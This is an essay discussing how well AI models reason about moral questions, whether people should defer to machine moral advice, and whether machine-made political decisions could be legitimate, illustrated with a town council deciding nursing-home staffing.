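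Chiu and colleagues tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. They mainly scored the "thinking traces" that the models write before their final answers. On average, the traces met about four fifths of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those on logical process, which cover how a response weighs conflicting considerations. Gemini 2.5 Pro met only 27 percent of the logical process criteria, despite its reputation in mathematics and programming. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to mention the patients in a dilemma about using AI for mental health support.

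These results would worry the council, since it needs help trading off safety against company. *MoReBench* also has a companion set of 150 scenarios in which researchers told models to reason within a given moral theory. The models scored about 65 percent with both Kant's ethics of duty and Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58 percent with Aristotle's ethics of virtue. A councillor who asked what a kind and decent home would do might get a weaker answer than one who asked about duties or total benefit.

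If a model's stated reasoning is connected to its answer, models with better traces should also give better answers. Chiu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between trace scores and answer scores, which could easily be chance with so few models. When they adjusted for length, it rose to 0.47, which was still not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the reasoning in the traces has no effect on the answers, since a model might reason well and then summarise badly. But a councillor who has read a good trace can't assume that the recommendation below it is equally good. For the commercial models, the traces were mostly summaries that the companies provide instead of the full traces.

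Zhu and Lazar think that *MoReBench* underestimates the models. They asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had done. On 100 of the dilemmas, criteria by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84 to 89 percent of the content of the philosophers' lists, though the same models had scored only around 70 with ordinary answers. An ordinary answer follows one line of thought and leaves things out, so an omission doesn't show that the model couldn't identify the point.

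They also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too demanding. *MoReBench* told the philosophers to write criteria that most good responses would meet, but some required a response to make several points at once or to put a point in a particular way. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 find and rewrite the criteria that broke this rule, with Gemini 3.1 Pro checking the changes. The two models changed 44 percent of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

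The first argument is good evidence that models have the relevant concepts, since they can list most of what a philosopher would mention. The rewriting is less convincing, because on the new criteria Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. It seems more likely that the test had become too easy to tell them apart than that very small models reason about morality almost as well as the largest ones. Language models also proposed the changes, reviewed them and marked the answers, so any blind spot they share could have raised the scores.

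Zhu and Lazar rightly say that nobody can interpret a middling score without knowing how people would do on the same task. In a small comparison in *MoReBench*, the experts' careful arguments for opposite conclusions scored only a little over half marks. But those arguments were about 500 words long and covered only 30 dilemmas, so they can't settle whether people or AI systems reason better.

The lists also differed in content. In 100 dilemmas that Zhu and Lazar chose because the philosophers' lists had the most to add, the models still contributed more than twice as many unshared points, but almost half of these concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides fairly or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some philosophers would not count these as moral considerations. The philosophers' unshared points more often concerned effects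 on institutions, society and the public (198 against 135), and effects on careers, money and reputation (152 against 85). In the nursing home case, such points would include what happens to the night nurses and whether the town still trusts the home.

So a current model would probably give the council a useful list of considerations, which councillors could check against what nurses and families say. It is less clear whether the model would weigh them well. Zhu and Lazar say that their method doesn't test whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasoning, and that a model might do well on their task but fail in messier settings, where it has to work out for itself what matters. The scenarios in *MoReBench* state the relevant facts, in about 195 words on average, but the council has no such written account of what residents think about at three in the morning.

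### Stability when the wording changes

A model that reasons well about one version of a question may still reach a different answer when it is rephrased. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 for this. The models and 285 people responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group.

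In the group problems, the models were more altruistic than the people. In the moral dilemmas, however, Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that they showed two biases. They favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. Unlike the people, they also leaned towards answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. Both biases reappeared in a second experiment with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, and in a third with everyday quarrels from the online forum Reddit.

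One councillor might ask the program, "Should the home replace four night nurses with robots?" Another might ask, "Should the home keep its four night nurses instead of replacing them with robots?" A program with a strong lean towards "no" could tell the first councillor to keep the nurses and the second to replace them, and give each a page of sensible reasons. The bias towards inaction would be harder to spot, because advice to keep the nurses might look like concern for the residents. Councillors would notice it only if they asked about an imagined home that already used robots and the program advised keeping the robots.

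The final experiment suggests that the biases come from training a model to be a good chatbot. The version of Llama 3.1 that its makers had trained in this way showed them, but a version that had only learned to predict text didn't, and neither did one that researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's responses are therefore not enough to detect such faults, and that researchers should test for inconsistency directly. This is another reason for caution about the Appiah study, because training a model to produce answers that people like may help make its advice unstable.

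Irrelevant details can have a similar effect. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), researchers added emotionally charged material to a prompt without changing any morally relevant fact. This could shift the models' judgements by more than 30 percent, even in cases with little ambiguity. The paper also mentions experiments suggesting that the smell of cinnamon rolls or the level of background noise affects human moral judgement. But the moods of a dozen councillors may partly cancel out, whereas every council that consulted the same model could get the same error.

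A change in a model's answer isn't always an error, though. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varies dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking a rule, describing the suffering vividly, or changing the relationship between the people involved. A nurse owes her own patient things that a passer-by doesn't, so a model that ignored that relationship would be consistent but wrong. Evaluators have to decide which changes should matter before they can count a model's response to them as an error, and there is no answer key for that either.

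A model's moral advice can also change when the model is updated. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on perhaps the two most famous dilemmas in ethics became more utilitarian from one version to the next. If the supplier of the council's program updated the underlying model, the home's priorities could shift in the same way without anyone in the town having argued for it.

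In a paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their "facsimile problem" as the possibility that a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Haas and colleagues also say that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives.

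*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes looking for structural conditions of competence without comparing models to people. A simple example is transitivity, which *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses as a test. If a program ranks safety above company and company above cost, it should also rank safety above cost. If it ranks cost above safety, its rankings are circular, and its recommendation may depend on which pair of values someone asks about first. Researchers can detect this fault without knowing the right ranking.

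Passing the test would show much less than failing it. A program that always put cost above everything else, however the question was worded, would be consistent but a terrible adviser. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a similar point in the title of their paper, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

The favourable and unfavourable results also come from different generations of models. Zhu and Lazar's high scores belong to models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Cheung and colleagues found biases in GPT-4o and its contemporaries. Companies have since released newer models. The biases seem to come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot, and companies still use such training. Developers may have reduced the biases, but it is not safe to assume that they disappeared as models became more capable.

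### Judgement about technology policy

Some of these tests include questions about technology or public policy. Takemoto's questions were about driverless cars. One of Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas was about whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health, and the models were more inclined than people to leave the law unchanged. *MoReBench* includes a dilemma about AI chess tutors, in which coaches worry that students will stop thinking for themselves. But none of these studies was designed to measure how well models judge technology policy. *MoReBench* reports its main results by model and by type of criterion rather than by topic, so its overall scores may not reflect how well models do on such questions.

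The tests also leave out a good part of the council's task. Each dilemma in *MoReBench* offers two courses of action, so a model can score well without noticing a third, such as buying the robots and keeping every nurse.

The council could test some of this before taking any advice. It could ask the question in both directions, describe the robots once as new and once as the existing arrangement, and see whether the recommendation changed. It could also leave out a fact every night nurse knows, such as that two residents are deaf, and see whether the program asks about their hearing before recommending a robot that gives spoken warnings.

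## If a machine judged better than people, should people defer to it?

Current systems judge unreliably, but later ones may not. Suppose the council learned that a new program answers moral questions correctly 95 times in 100, while a typical councillor manages 80. This assumes that moral questions have correct answers and that someone could count how often each gets them right. Both assumptions are doubtful, but even if both held, no amount of testing would settle whether it would be a mistake for a councillor to vote for a staffing plan simply because the program recommended it.

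A councillor who accepts a program's moral conclusion because she trusts the program, without understanding the reasons for it, is engaging in moral deference. If she reads the program's argument and finds it convincing, she isn't deferring in this sense, even if she would never have thought of the argument herself.

### Why people might defer

People often defer to experts on non-moral questions. Few patients, for example, read the clinical trials before taking the tablets their doctor prescribes. The ethicist Nikolaj Møller argues in Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* that it is equally reasonable to follow moral advice from someone who judges better. Applying words such as "bullying" and "coward" correctly takes skill, and some people have more of it than others. A man who suspects that someone is harassing his friend at work may be too fond of the friend to judge,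 so he might sensibly ask an outsider and act on the answer. Møller thinks a moral adviser should have relevant experience and be free from distorting influences such as racial bias.

Councillors may well lack the second credential. A councillor whose mother once fell and lay on the bathroom floor until morning may give falls too much weight, and one whose brother is a night nurse may give them too little.

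Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, recounts an example by the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter is sincerely opposed to sexism but bad at recognising it unless it is flagrant. When women he knows call a man sexist, he sometimes can't see why, even after they explain. Jones thinks Peter should believe them anyway. If he waited until he saw the reasons, he would keep making mistakes in the cases he is worst at judging.

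Some people defer more systematically. In *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?*, a Practical Ethics blogger describes "outsourcing" questions about diet, fair trade and the environment to people who have had more time to think about them. The blogger chooses people with a roughly similar outlook and occasionally checks their reasoning with a "spot test."

A councillor has a further reason to defer because she is deciding for other people. If the program is right in 15 of every 100 cases where she would be wrong, the residents bear the consequences when she insists on making up her own mind. Similarly, a surgeon who ignored a better colleague's advice because she wanted to work everything out herself would be putting her own development ahead of her patient.

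### Google Morals

Many people nevertheless feel that there is something wrong with moral deference. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) says he happily relies on Google Maps to find his way around New York, then imagines Google Morals, an app that gives correct answers to moral questions. Someone who wonders whether the taste of a steak justifies an animal's suffering can type in the question and believe the answer. Relying on the map seems sensible, but relying on the moral app does not. According to *A plea for moral deference*, philosophers have called such deference "unacceptable," "off-putting" and "fishy."

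Howell doesn't think deferring is always wrong, since children have to do it and a sociopath often should. But he thinks some kinds are worse than others. Taking an expert's word on whether an animal can feel pain is harmless, because that is a question of fact. It is more troubling to ask a priest to work out what one's values imply when they conflict, and most troubling to ask him what to value.

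In her influential paper *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills accepts that people can gain moral knowledge by deferring, but argues that they don't gain moral understanding that way. In her view, moral understanding consists of abilities such as explaining a conclusion and applying it to similar cases. People acquire these abilities mainly by practice. A councillor who has learned from the program only that robots should stay off the dementia floor can't say whether they should also stay off the floor where two residents are deaf.

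Hills thinks that understanding also affects the worth of what people do:

1. A morally worthy action is a right action done for the reasons that make it right.
2. Someone who acts on pure deference doesn't grasp those reasons.
3. Therefore, her action may be right, but it isn't morally worthy.

A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to has done the right thing, and may mean well, but he hasn't acted for the reasons that make it right.

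Howell rejects this part of the argument. Suppose Sally and Bobby both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. The priest is the source of Sally's belief but not her reason for acting. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people who defer care only about obeying. It is less effective against Hills, because Sally still doesn't know why lying is wrong, so she may not notice when a misleading silence is wrong for the same reason.

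Julia Markovits, another critic whom Hills discusses, gives the example of a patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommended it. The doctor's advice gives her a good reason to take it, so she seems to do the right thing for the right reason. Hills replies that, on this view, it is hard to distinguish the patient's achievement from the doctor's.

Even if Hills is right about moral worth, it doesn't follow that people should ignore a reliable adviser. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that deferring often falls short of an ideal, but denies that deferring is therefore bad, or that people would understand more if they disregarded the advice. This seems right. A councillor who doesn't know why the robots should stay off the dementia floor won't find out by refusing to read the program's recommendation. If she votes against it, she will still lack understanding and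 will also be wrong. Hills accepts much of this. She thinks that a fully virtuous person would rarely defer, but that people with poor judgement may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

Paulina Sliwa doubts that deference itself is what bothers people. As Hills reports her argument, some of the standard examples involve people who don't know whether it is wrong to kill the innocent. Their ignorance is disturbing, but it would be odd to blame them for trying to learn. Other examples involve disputed questions, such as eating meat, where it is hard to find a reliable adviser. In others, the person seems to be trying to escape responsibility. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa also argues that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it leaves out first-hand experience. A night nurse may know that it would be cruel to leave a particular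 resident alone, although she would struggle to state the principle.

Howell makes a similar point with a character called Unsophisticated Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it but is bad at explaining herself. He contrasts her with Sam, who has written one excellent dissertation defending utilitarianism and another attacking it. Sam can explain what either theory implies about any case, so he asks Google Morals which one is true. Once he has the answer, he passes all of Hills's tests, yet Ursula seems to have something he lacks.

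Howell argues that moral beliefs should be connected to the rest of a person's character. A generous person believes that she should give, wants to give, and is glad when she has. Someone who learns from an app that he should give may believe it and still resent giving. Because he doesn't know what supports the belief, he also may not notice when it conflicts with his other beliefs. Hills replies that a belief acquired this way can later become part of someone's character, and that beliefs people form for themselves can be just as disconnected from their character.

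These objections are mostly about the person who defers, and Howell says explicitly that what that person does may be fine. The objections would matter a great deal to someone deciding how to live, but less to a resident who wants to know whether anyone will come when she calls. If deferring to the machine produced better plans, she might reasonably prefer a council that deferred to a wiser one that got her rota wrong.

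But she has another reason to care about the councillors' judgement. Howell notes that even someone who tried to defer about everything would have to recognise a moral question. If the supplier changed the robots' night-time voice from a nurse's to a recording of each resident's child, a councillor who regarded this as a technical setting would never ask the program about it, however reliable its answers were.

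### An advisor and a questioner

Designers could try to give people some of the benefit of a better judge without having them simply adopt its conclusions. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose a machine based on Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer gives everyone the same verdict, but the proposed advisor would take account of each user's own principles and values. They argue that it would respect and even enhance the user's autonomy, and help her reach reflective equilibrium, a state in which her principles and judgements about particular cases fit together.

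An advisor of this kind might help a councillor, Helen, who is inclined to vote for robots in every bedroom. It might first ask for her principles. She says that the home should prevent serious injuries, that residents should decide what happens in their own rooms, and that the second principle normally takes priority when only the resident is at risk. The advisor then collects the facts, including that 11 of the 40 residents don't want a machine in their bedroom. It also checks how Helen has applied her principles before, and finds that she opposed bedroom cameras last year although they would have reduced falls. It concludes that her principles favour robots in the corridors and in the bedrooms of the 29 residents who don't object. Helen then either accepts the recommendation or decides that she no longer believes one of her principles.

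In Howell's terms, Helen is like the person who asks a priest to apply values she already holds, so her deference is milder. The advisor also helps counter people's tendency to apply a principle to their opponents and forget it when it is inconvenient. But she can't decide whether to change her mind about the robots or regret her vote on the cameras from consistency alone. And if she believed that old people should do as they are told, an impartial advisor would help her apply that principle to everyone.

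The design also gives up some of the better judgment that made deference attractive. If the program judges better than Helen, presumably that is partly because it has better values or weighs them better. An advisor that works from her principles corrects her reasoning but keeps her mistakes about what matters.

In 2020 Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant that would only ask questions. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes this approach as one of dialogue and critical questioning, in which the machine helps people reflect but doesn't decide moral questions for them.

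Such an assistant might begin by asking Helen what she means by "safe," and whether a resident who is too frightened of the robot to get up at night would count. She says no, so it asks how she would find out whether residents were frightened. It might then ask how the robots differ from the cameras she opposed. She answers that a robot can lift someone who has fallen and a camera can't. The assistant asks whether that difference matters to a resident who has said she would rather wait for a nurse. After half an hour Helen may reach the advisor's conclusion, or she may still want a robot in every bedroom. Either way, she will be better able to explain her view to the residents' families, and she will have practised most of the abilities on Hills's list.

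However, a program that asks questions isn't neutral. If it asked nine questions about falls and one about loneliness, Helen would probably leave the conversation thinking mainly about falls, and she might be more confident in her conclusion because it felt like her own. She also benefits less from the program's accuracy when it only asks questions. If she makes a serious mistake that the program could have prevented, the quality of its questions won't make up for the harm to residents.

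Since the council isn't facing an emergency, Helen could use both designs. She could go through the questions first, write down her own view, and then ask for a recommendation. If the recommendation differed from her view, she would know where to look for a mistake, which might be hers or the program's.

### Losing the skill

Helen may also become a worse judge if she seldom has to judge. In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor warned of moral deskilling, in which people lose moral skills because machines take over the work that would have exercised them. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman express a related worry in Aristotle's terms. *Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026) summarises their view as the claim that people develop practical wisdom by using it, and that using it is part of living well. If machines take over hiring, loans and the allocation of resources, people lose this activity even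 when the machines decide more fairly.

Yang replies that people will not defer enough for this to happen. Machines can't bear responsibility, so people will have to answer for the decisions, which gives them a reason to stay involved. But responsibility can also give people a reason to defer. A councillor who expects to answer for a bad rota may decide that her safest defence is to have followed the most accurate program available.

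In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) imagines an AI system that carries out tasks perfectly, without factual mistakes or bias, once people have specified the goals. The system has no authority to decide which goals people should pursue. Yao argues that even with such a system, people who stop learning how to do the work so that they can concentrate on choosing goals may lose the ability to choose goals too, because much of that ability comes from doing the work.

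Suppose the council argues for weeks and settles on a limit of 45 falls a year, because the residents value company and some of them would rather take the risk. The program meets the limit every year. By the sixth year, half the councillors are new and took no part in the argument. They still have the power to change the limit, but they have never worked out a rota with the nurses or had to tell a family why the home accepts any falls at all. Some of them want to lower the limit to 30 because fewer falls sounds better. Yao calls this kind of loss "capacity dissolution". People become less able to explain, challenge or repair the work while it keeps getting done, often better than before, and the early signs are easy to miss because they look like improvements.

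Yao doesn't claim that every lost skill matters. Most people no longer grind grain or navigate by the stars, and few of them are worse off for it. Not everyone needs to understand everything, either, as long as enough people can question the goals and act on the answers. For example, citizens delegate lawmaking to representatives without losing control, because they can still criticise and replace them.

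The argument is plausible, but Yao says it is conceptual and does not measure learning loss. The automation research Yao cites supports a narrower claim, that people still have to monitor machines that perform well and may rely on them too much. People can fail to check a machine without losing the ability to judge for themselves. To test for moral deskilling directly, researchers could let some councils use a machine advisor for several years while others did without, then take it away and compare how well both groups noticed and weighed moral considerations. The researchers would still need an agreed way to mark the results.

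There is also reason to expect the loss to be limited, because people practise moral judgement with their children, friends and colleagues, and councillors who let a program plan the rota would still have to do that. They seem more likely to lose knowledge specific to the work, such as what residents will risk to keep their bedroom doors shut. That would still be a serious loss for a council that sets a nursing home's goals.

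### How people respond to machine advice

People can dislike the idea of machine judgement and still be swayed by it, so whether to defer to machines is a practical question. In 2018 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that people are averse to machines making moral decisions. But in 2023 Krügel and colleagues found that moral advice from a chatbot shifted people's judgements even though the advice was inconsistent. If the chatbot could have given the opposite advice on another day, its users' opinions depended partly on when they asked.

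Köbis and colleagues found in 2025 that delegating to AI can also increase dishonesty. One possible reason is that a person who would never falsify a figure herself may find it easier to ask a program for a good result without looking closely at how it gets one. A manager who told a program to keep reported falls under 45 might end up with fewer reports instead of fewer falls. So even a program with excellent judgement would need safeguards against users who wanted a particular result regardless of what it judged best.

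Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, asked whether people are more willing to accept a machine that only enforces moral rules made by someone else. In their first experiment, 259 people read about a shoe company that wanted to avoid unethical suppliers. Half read that an AI system checked that the company kept to its standards, and half read that a company executive did. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their likelihood of buying the shoes at an average of 4.88 with the AI system and 4.53 with the executive. An experiment with 396 Australian students found similar differences for T-shirts and milk. In a third experiment, in which 299 people read about a bank, the gap was larger (5.24 against 4.21), and people suspected the AI system of fewer ulterior motives.

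The researchers think this suspicion explains the preference. To test this, they told some of 601 new participants that the AI system or the executive had previously put profit before ethics. If people preferred the machine because they thought it had no ulterior motives, this information should have removed its advantage. Ratings fell sharply for both, but the gap stayed almost the same, at about 0.3 points. Participants still suspected the executive more, so the researchers suggest that people's distrust of human motives is too deep for one piece of information to remove. That may be true, but the experiment didn't support their explanation in the way it was designed to.

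The comparison also favoured the machine, because participants read about financial incentives to break the rules and the human checker was an executive of the company that stood to profit. An independent inspector would have been a fairer comparison.

The last experiment dropped the word "executive" and named the human Everett. In it, 302 Americans rated whether Everett or Evalu8 would produce more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the machine). The average rating was 47 when the job was to enforce existing rules and 34 when it was to decide what the rules should be. On average, then, people leaned towards the human for both jobs, but only slightly for enforcement.

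These participants judged companies from the outside, and none had to follow a machine's moral advice. Still, the results suggest that families might tolerate a program that checks whether the home keeps its promise of two nurses per floor, but object if the program had chosen that number. They might also trust the checker too much. A program can't earn a bonus, but its supplier may want to keep its contract with the home and can adjust what the program counts as a violation.

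### When everyone asks the same machine

A council voting by majority can be more accurate than the program, even though the program is right 95 percent of the time and each councillor only 80. Suppose the council has eleven members whose mistakes are independent. Six or more will rarely be wrong at once, so a majority vote will be right about 98.8 percent of the time, an effect the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If all eleven defer to the program, each councillor becomes more accurate, but the council will be right only 95 percent of the time and will make about four times as many mistakes.

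In practice, people's mistakes are not independent. Suppose that on one question in ten the whole town shares a prejudice that misleads every councillor, and that on the rest each councillor is right eight times out of nine. Each is still right 80 percent of the time, but the majority is now right only about 90 percent of the time, and the council would do better to follow the program. So the program's accuracy isn't enough to decide whether a group should defer to it. The group also needs to know how often its members make the same mistakes, and people have trouble seeing prejudices that everyone around them shares.

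The same thing happens on a larger scale when many councils use one program. If a hundred towns faced the same question and relied on their own judgement, some would probably get it wrong, and their residents could point to a neighbouring town that had done better. If they all deferred to the program, there would be a 95 percent chance that every town was right and a 5 percent chance that every town was wrong, with no neighbour to learn from. Using several companies' systems would help only to the extent that they made different mistakes.

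The size of the mistakes also matters. The *Practical Ethics* post says that when sensible people are wrong, there is usually a limit to how wrong they are, whereas a machine can fail in ways nobody would have predicted. Its example is a pair of simple pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book about flies was priced at $23 million. The blogger thinks that even if a machine outperformed people 99.99 percent of the time, the remaining 0.01 percent might be a reason for caution. If a person defers about her own diet, such a failure mostly harms her, but if a hundred councils defer about their nursing homes, it harms thousands of residents at once.

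This gives councillors a reason to reach their own view before they see the program's, even if each of them is a worse judge than the program. If most of them independently reject a plan that the program recommends, either they share a prejudice or the program has made one of its rare mistakes. They can't tell which from the disagreement alone, but if they had deferred, they would not have known there was anything to investigate.

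## Could a political decision made by a machine be legitimate?

A resident who had lost her night nurse might ask what right the council had to decide this. The councillors could answer that the town elected them, that they argued the matter in public, and that she can vote against them next spring. If they had let the program that is right 95 times in 100 decide, they could add that its plan was probably the best one, but that wouldn't explain what right they had to impose it.

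### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, explains why. He discusses epistocracy, rule by those who know best, which Plato defended. The argument for it goes like this:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that doesn't depend on who makes them.
2. A few people know better than everyone else which decisions those are.
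3. Knowing better gives a person the right to rule.
4. Therefore, those few people have the right to rule.

Estlund is willing to grant the first two premises but rejects the third. He calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietitian may know what her neighbor should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to decide what he eats.

On Estlund's view, nobody has authority over other people unless the justification for it is acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, a term that excludes mad or vicious views. Rule by the wise fails this test because decent people disagree about who is wise. Even if a group passed every examination, its members might share a bias that the examiners didn't think to look for, perhaps because the examiners had it too. Giving everyone one vote avoids having to decide who is wiser. Estlund doesn't think fairness is enough, since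 tossing a coin is also fair, so he also requires a procedure to do better than chance. The quality of decisions therefore contributes to legitimacy but isn't sufficient for it.

The program's 95 percent score is open to the same objection, because somebody had to decide which answers were right. A daughter who cares more about her father having company than about his falls could reasonably reject those decisions. She would have less reason to reject a record of how well the program predicted falls, because anyone can count falls. So the objection is strongest where the council's decision depends on values, and the council can still rely on the program for forecasts.

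### The strongest case for machine rule

Estlund's objection protects people from self-appointed experts, but it can also leave them with incompetent rulers. In *Against Democracy*, Jason Brennan (2016) compares voters to a jury. If jurors slept through the evidence or convicted a man because they disliked his religion, they would have no right to send him to prison. Governments also impose their decisions by force, so Brennan thinks people have a right to decisions made competently and in good faith. He wanted to give knowledgeable citizens more power and didn't have machines in mind, but his argument easily extends to machines.

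Suppose three councillors voted on the night staff without reading the report, a fourth owed the supplier a favour, and a resident broke her hip as a result. A program would have processed the report without being influenced by favours. The resident could fairly ask why she should bear the harm of leaving the decision to councillors, especially if she was too ill to vote for any of them.

Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020) makes a case of this kind in *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence*. He points out that AI already surpasses people at some tasks that require strategic reasoning and the analysis of vast amounts of data, and that few activities require these more than politics. He then assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI becomes better than people at forming policy, and considers five objections to letting it do so. He concludes that none of them defeats the proposal,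 provided that people control society's direction and fundamental goals and keep mechanisms for control and backup.

The objection from "political man" goes back to Aristotle, who thought that humans are political animals and that participating in public life is part of living well. People governed by machines might be comfortable but lack this part of a good life. Sætra doesn't find the objection decisive, because people would still choose the goals. Most people also take little part in politics now, which helps his case. But Aristotle's citizens held office and debated particular wars and treaties, and choosing general goals every few years is a poor substitute for that.

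Others object that a decision binds people only if they could participate in making it. Sætra replies that an AI technocracy might offer better means of participation than people have now. A program could take account of what all 40 residents want, whereas the council hears only from the three who are well enough to attend. This would be a gain, but it would not by itself give a resident the chance to change a councillor's mind. How far a system could give her that chance depends on tools that keep citizens involved.

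Sætra answers the objection that machines lack morality by having people supply the values and the machine find the policies. This is the weakest part of his defence, because a national government would need thousands of relative weights like the one between falls and company. If the machine sets the weights that people overlooked, it is choosing values.

Critics also object that citizens couldn't see how the machine reached its decisions. Sætra thinks this objection doesn't defeat technocracy either, and a defender could add that human politics isn't very transparent, since ministers conceal their motives and make deals in private. Yet a minister has to defend the result to people who can question her, and journalists sometimes uncover the private deals.

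The last objection is that a program can't be held accountable, because voters can't remove it from office or put it on trial. Sætra answers that people must be able to stop the system and govern without it. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because a backup government needs people who still know how to govern, and they would have to keep practising while the machine did the job better.

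With all these conditions, Sætra's technocracy resembles an elected government with an extraordinarily able civil service, in which people set the aims and can overrule or replace the officials. His defence of such an arrangement is fairly persuasive, but the arrangement's legitimacy then comes from the control that people keep, and the machine's ability only makes it more attractive.

### Automating the law

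In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, Duncan MacIntosh (2016) argues that the ideal of the rule of law requires people to automate the making, administration and enforcement of law as far as possible. Under the rule of law, people live by impartially applied principles rather than by the will of whoever holds office. Human officials are partial and weak-willed, they get tired, and they can't work out everything their principles imply. Engineers could build machines without these faults.

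The people who design the machines would have faults too. MacIntosh replies that designers can take their time, with colleagues checking the code and groups with different interests commenting on it, whereas a police officer may have to decide in seconds. A machine also wouldn't have to master the whole of morality. A detective doesn't need to know how to pick a jury, and a machine would likewise only have to do its own job as well as the fallible person who does it now.

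MacIntosh points out that this may presuppose a false picture of law. He distinguishes a rote conception, on which law is the literal application of unambiguous rules, from a deliberation conception, on which it is a continuing argument about what ambiguous rules should be and how they apply to particular cases. If the deliberation conception is right, machines could take over only the nearly mechanical parts of law, such as parking enforcement and routine tax returns. Even on the rote conception, people sometimes have to decide whether to break a law, and a machine that could do this might have to deliberate and justify itself as a person does.

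His argument works better for enforcing law than for making it. People want a referee to be impartial, but impartiality doesn't entitle the referee to write the rules. A rule that replaces nurses with robots has winners and losers no matter how evenly the council applies it, and the losers want a say in whether it is adopted.

Even in enforcement, perfect consistency has a drawback. A camera that fines every car outside the nursing home would also fine a man who stopped there at night because his mother was dying. A traffic warden might have torn up the ticket. The town could write an exception for such visits, but someone would first have to notice that the fine was wrong, and the man would need somebody to complain to.

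### Reasons that nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher worries about a different complaint, from people who can't find out why a machine decided as it did. He calls government by algorithm "algocracy" and models his argument on Estlund's. He asks what happens to legitimacy when public decisions depend on reasoning that people can't take part in or understand, and sets aside the familiar concern that governments collect data in secret.

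An official who refuses a permit can normally give a reason, such as that the building would block a fire exit. The applicant can dispute that reason, for example by showing that the exit is elsewhere, or campaign against the rule. If the refusal comes from a system whose calculations nobody can interpret, he can dispute only the system's explanation, if it gives one, and that explanation may be fluent without being the real reason. Estlund's experts could at least try to explain their decisions, so he is worse off than the people they would rule.

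Danaher considers two responses. People could resist by keeping such systems out of public decisions, but they would then lose whatever the systems do better, which may include saving lives. Or they could accommodate the systems, for example by demanding interpretable designs, appointing human reviewers, or using technology to improve their own reasoning. He doubts that either response will work without sacrificing other things people value in public decisions. Reviewers can help only if they understand the system, and the systems most worth using may be the hardest to understand.

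Danaher may be too pessimistic about decisions on the scale of the council's. If a program states its exchange rate between falls and company, a nurse can argue that the rate is too low. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a system, tested on evidence from Thailand, that keeps competing values separate instead of combining them into one score, and shows people the trade-offs. The paper claims that such systems can outperform traditional methods, but acknowledges that this doesn't automatically make them legitimate. Danaher's argument is strongest when the council buys a system that gives a single recommendation without showing the trade-offs behind it.

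### Who answers for the decision?

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can't predict what the machines will do after training and their users can't control it. Sparrow later made a similar argument about weapons. Such a gap would be especially damaging in politics, because people accept many decisions they dislike on the understanding that someone has to answer for them.

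AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* denies that there is any such gap in responsibility. A hundred years ago, operators ran lifts by hand. When lifts became automatic, responsibility for accidents moved to the manufacturer for a bad design, the building's owner for poor maintenance, or the passenger for misuse. The essay argues that public bodies can divide responsibility for AI in the same way.

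This is right in principle, but lifts are an easy case because everyone notices when one falls. A rota that makes residents a little lonelier every month does its harm gradually, with no single moment of failure. By the time a family complains, the councillors may blame the supplier, the supplier may blame the data, and the manager may blame the councillors' instructions.

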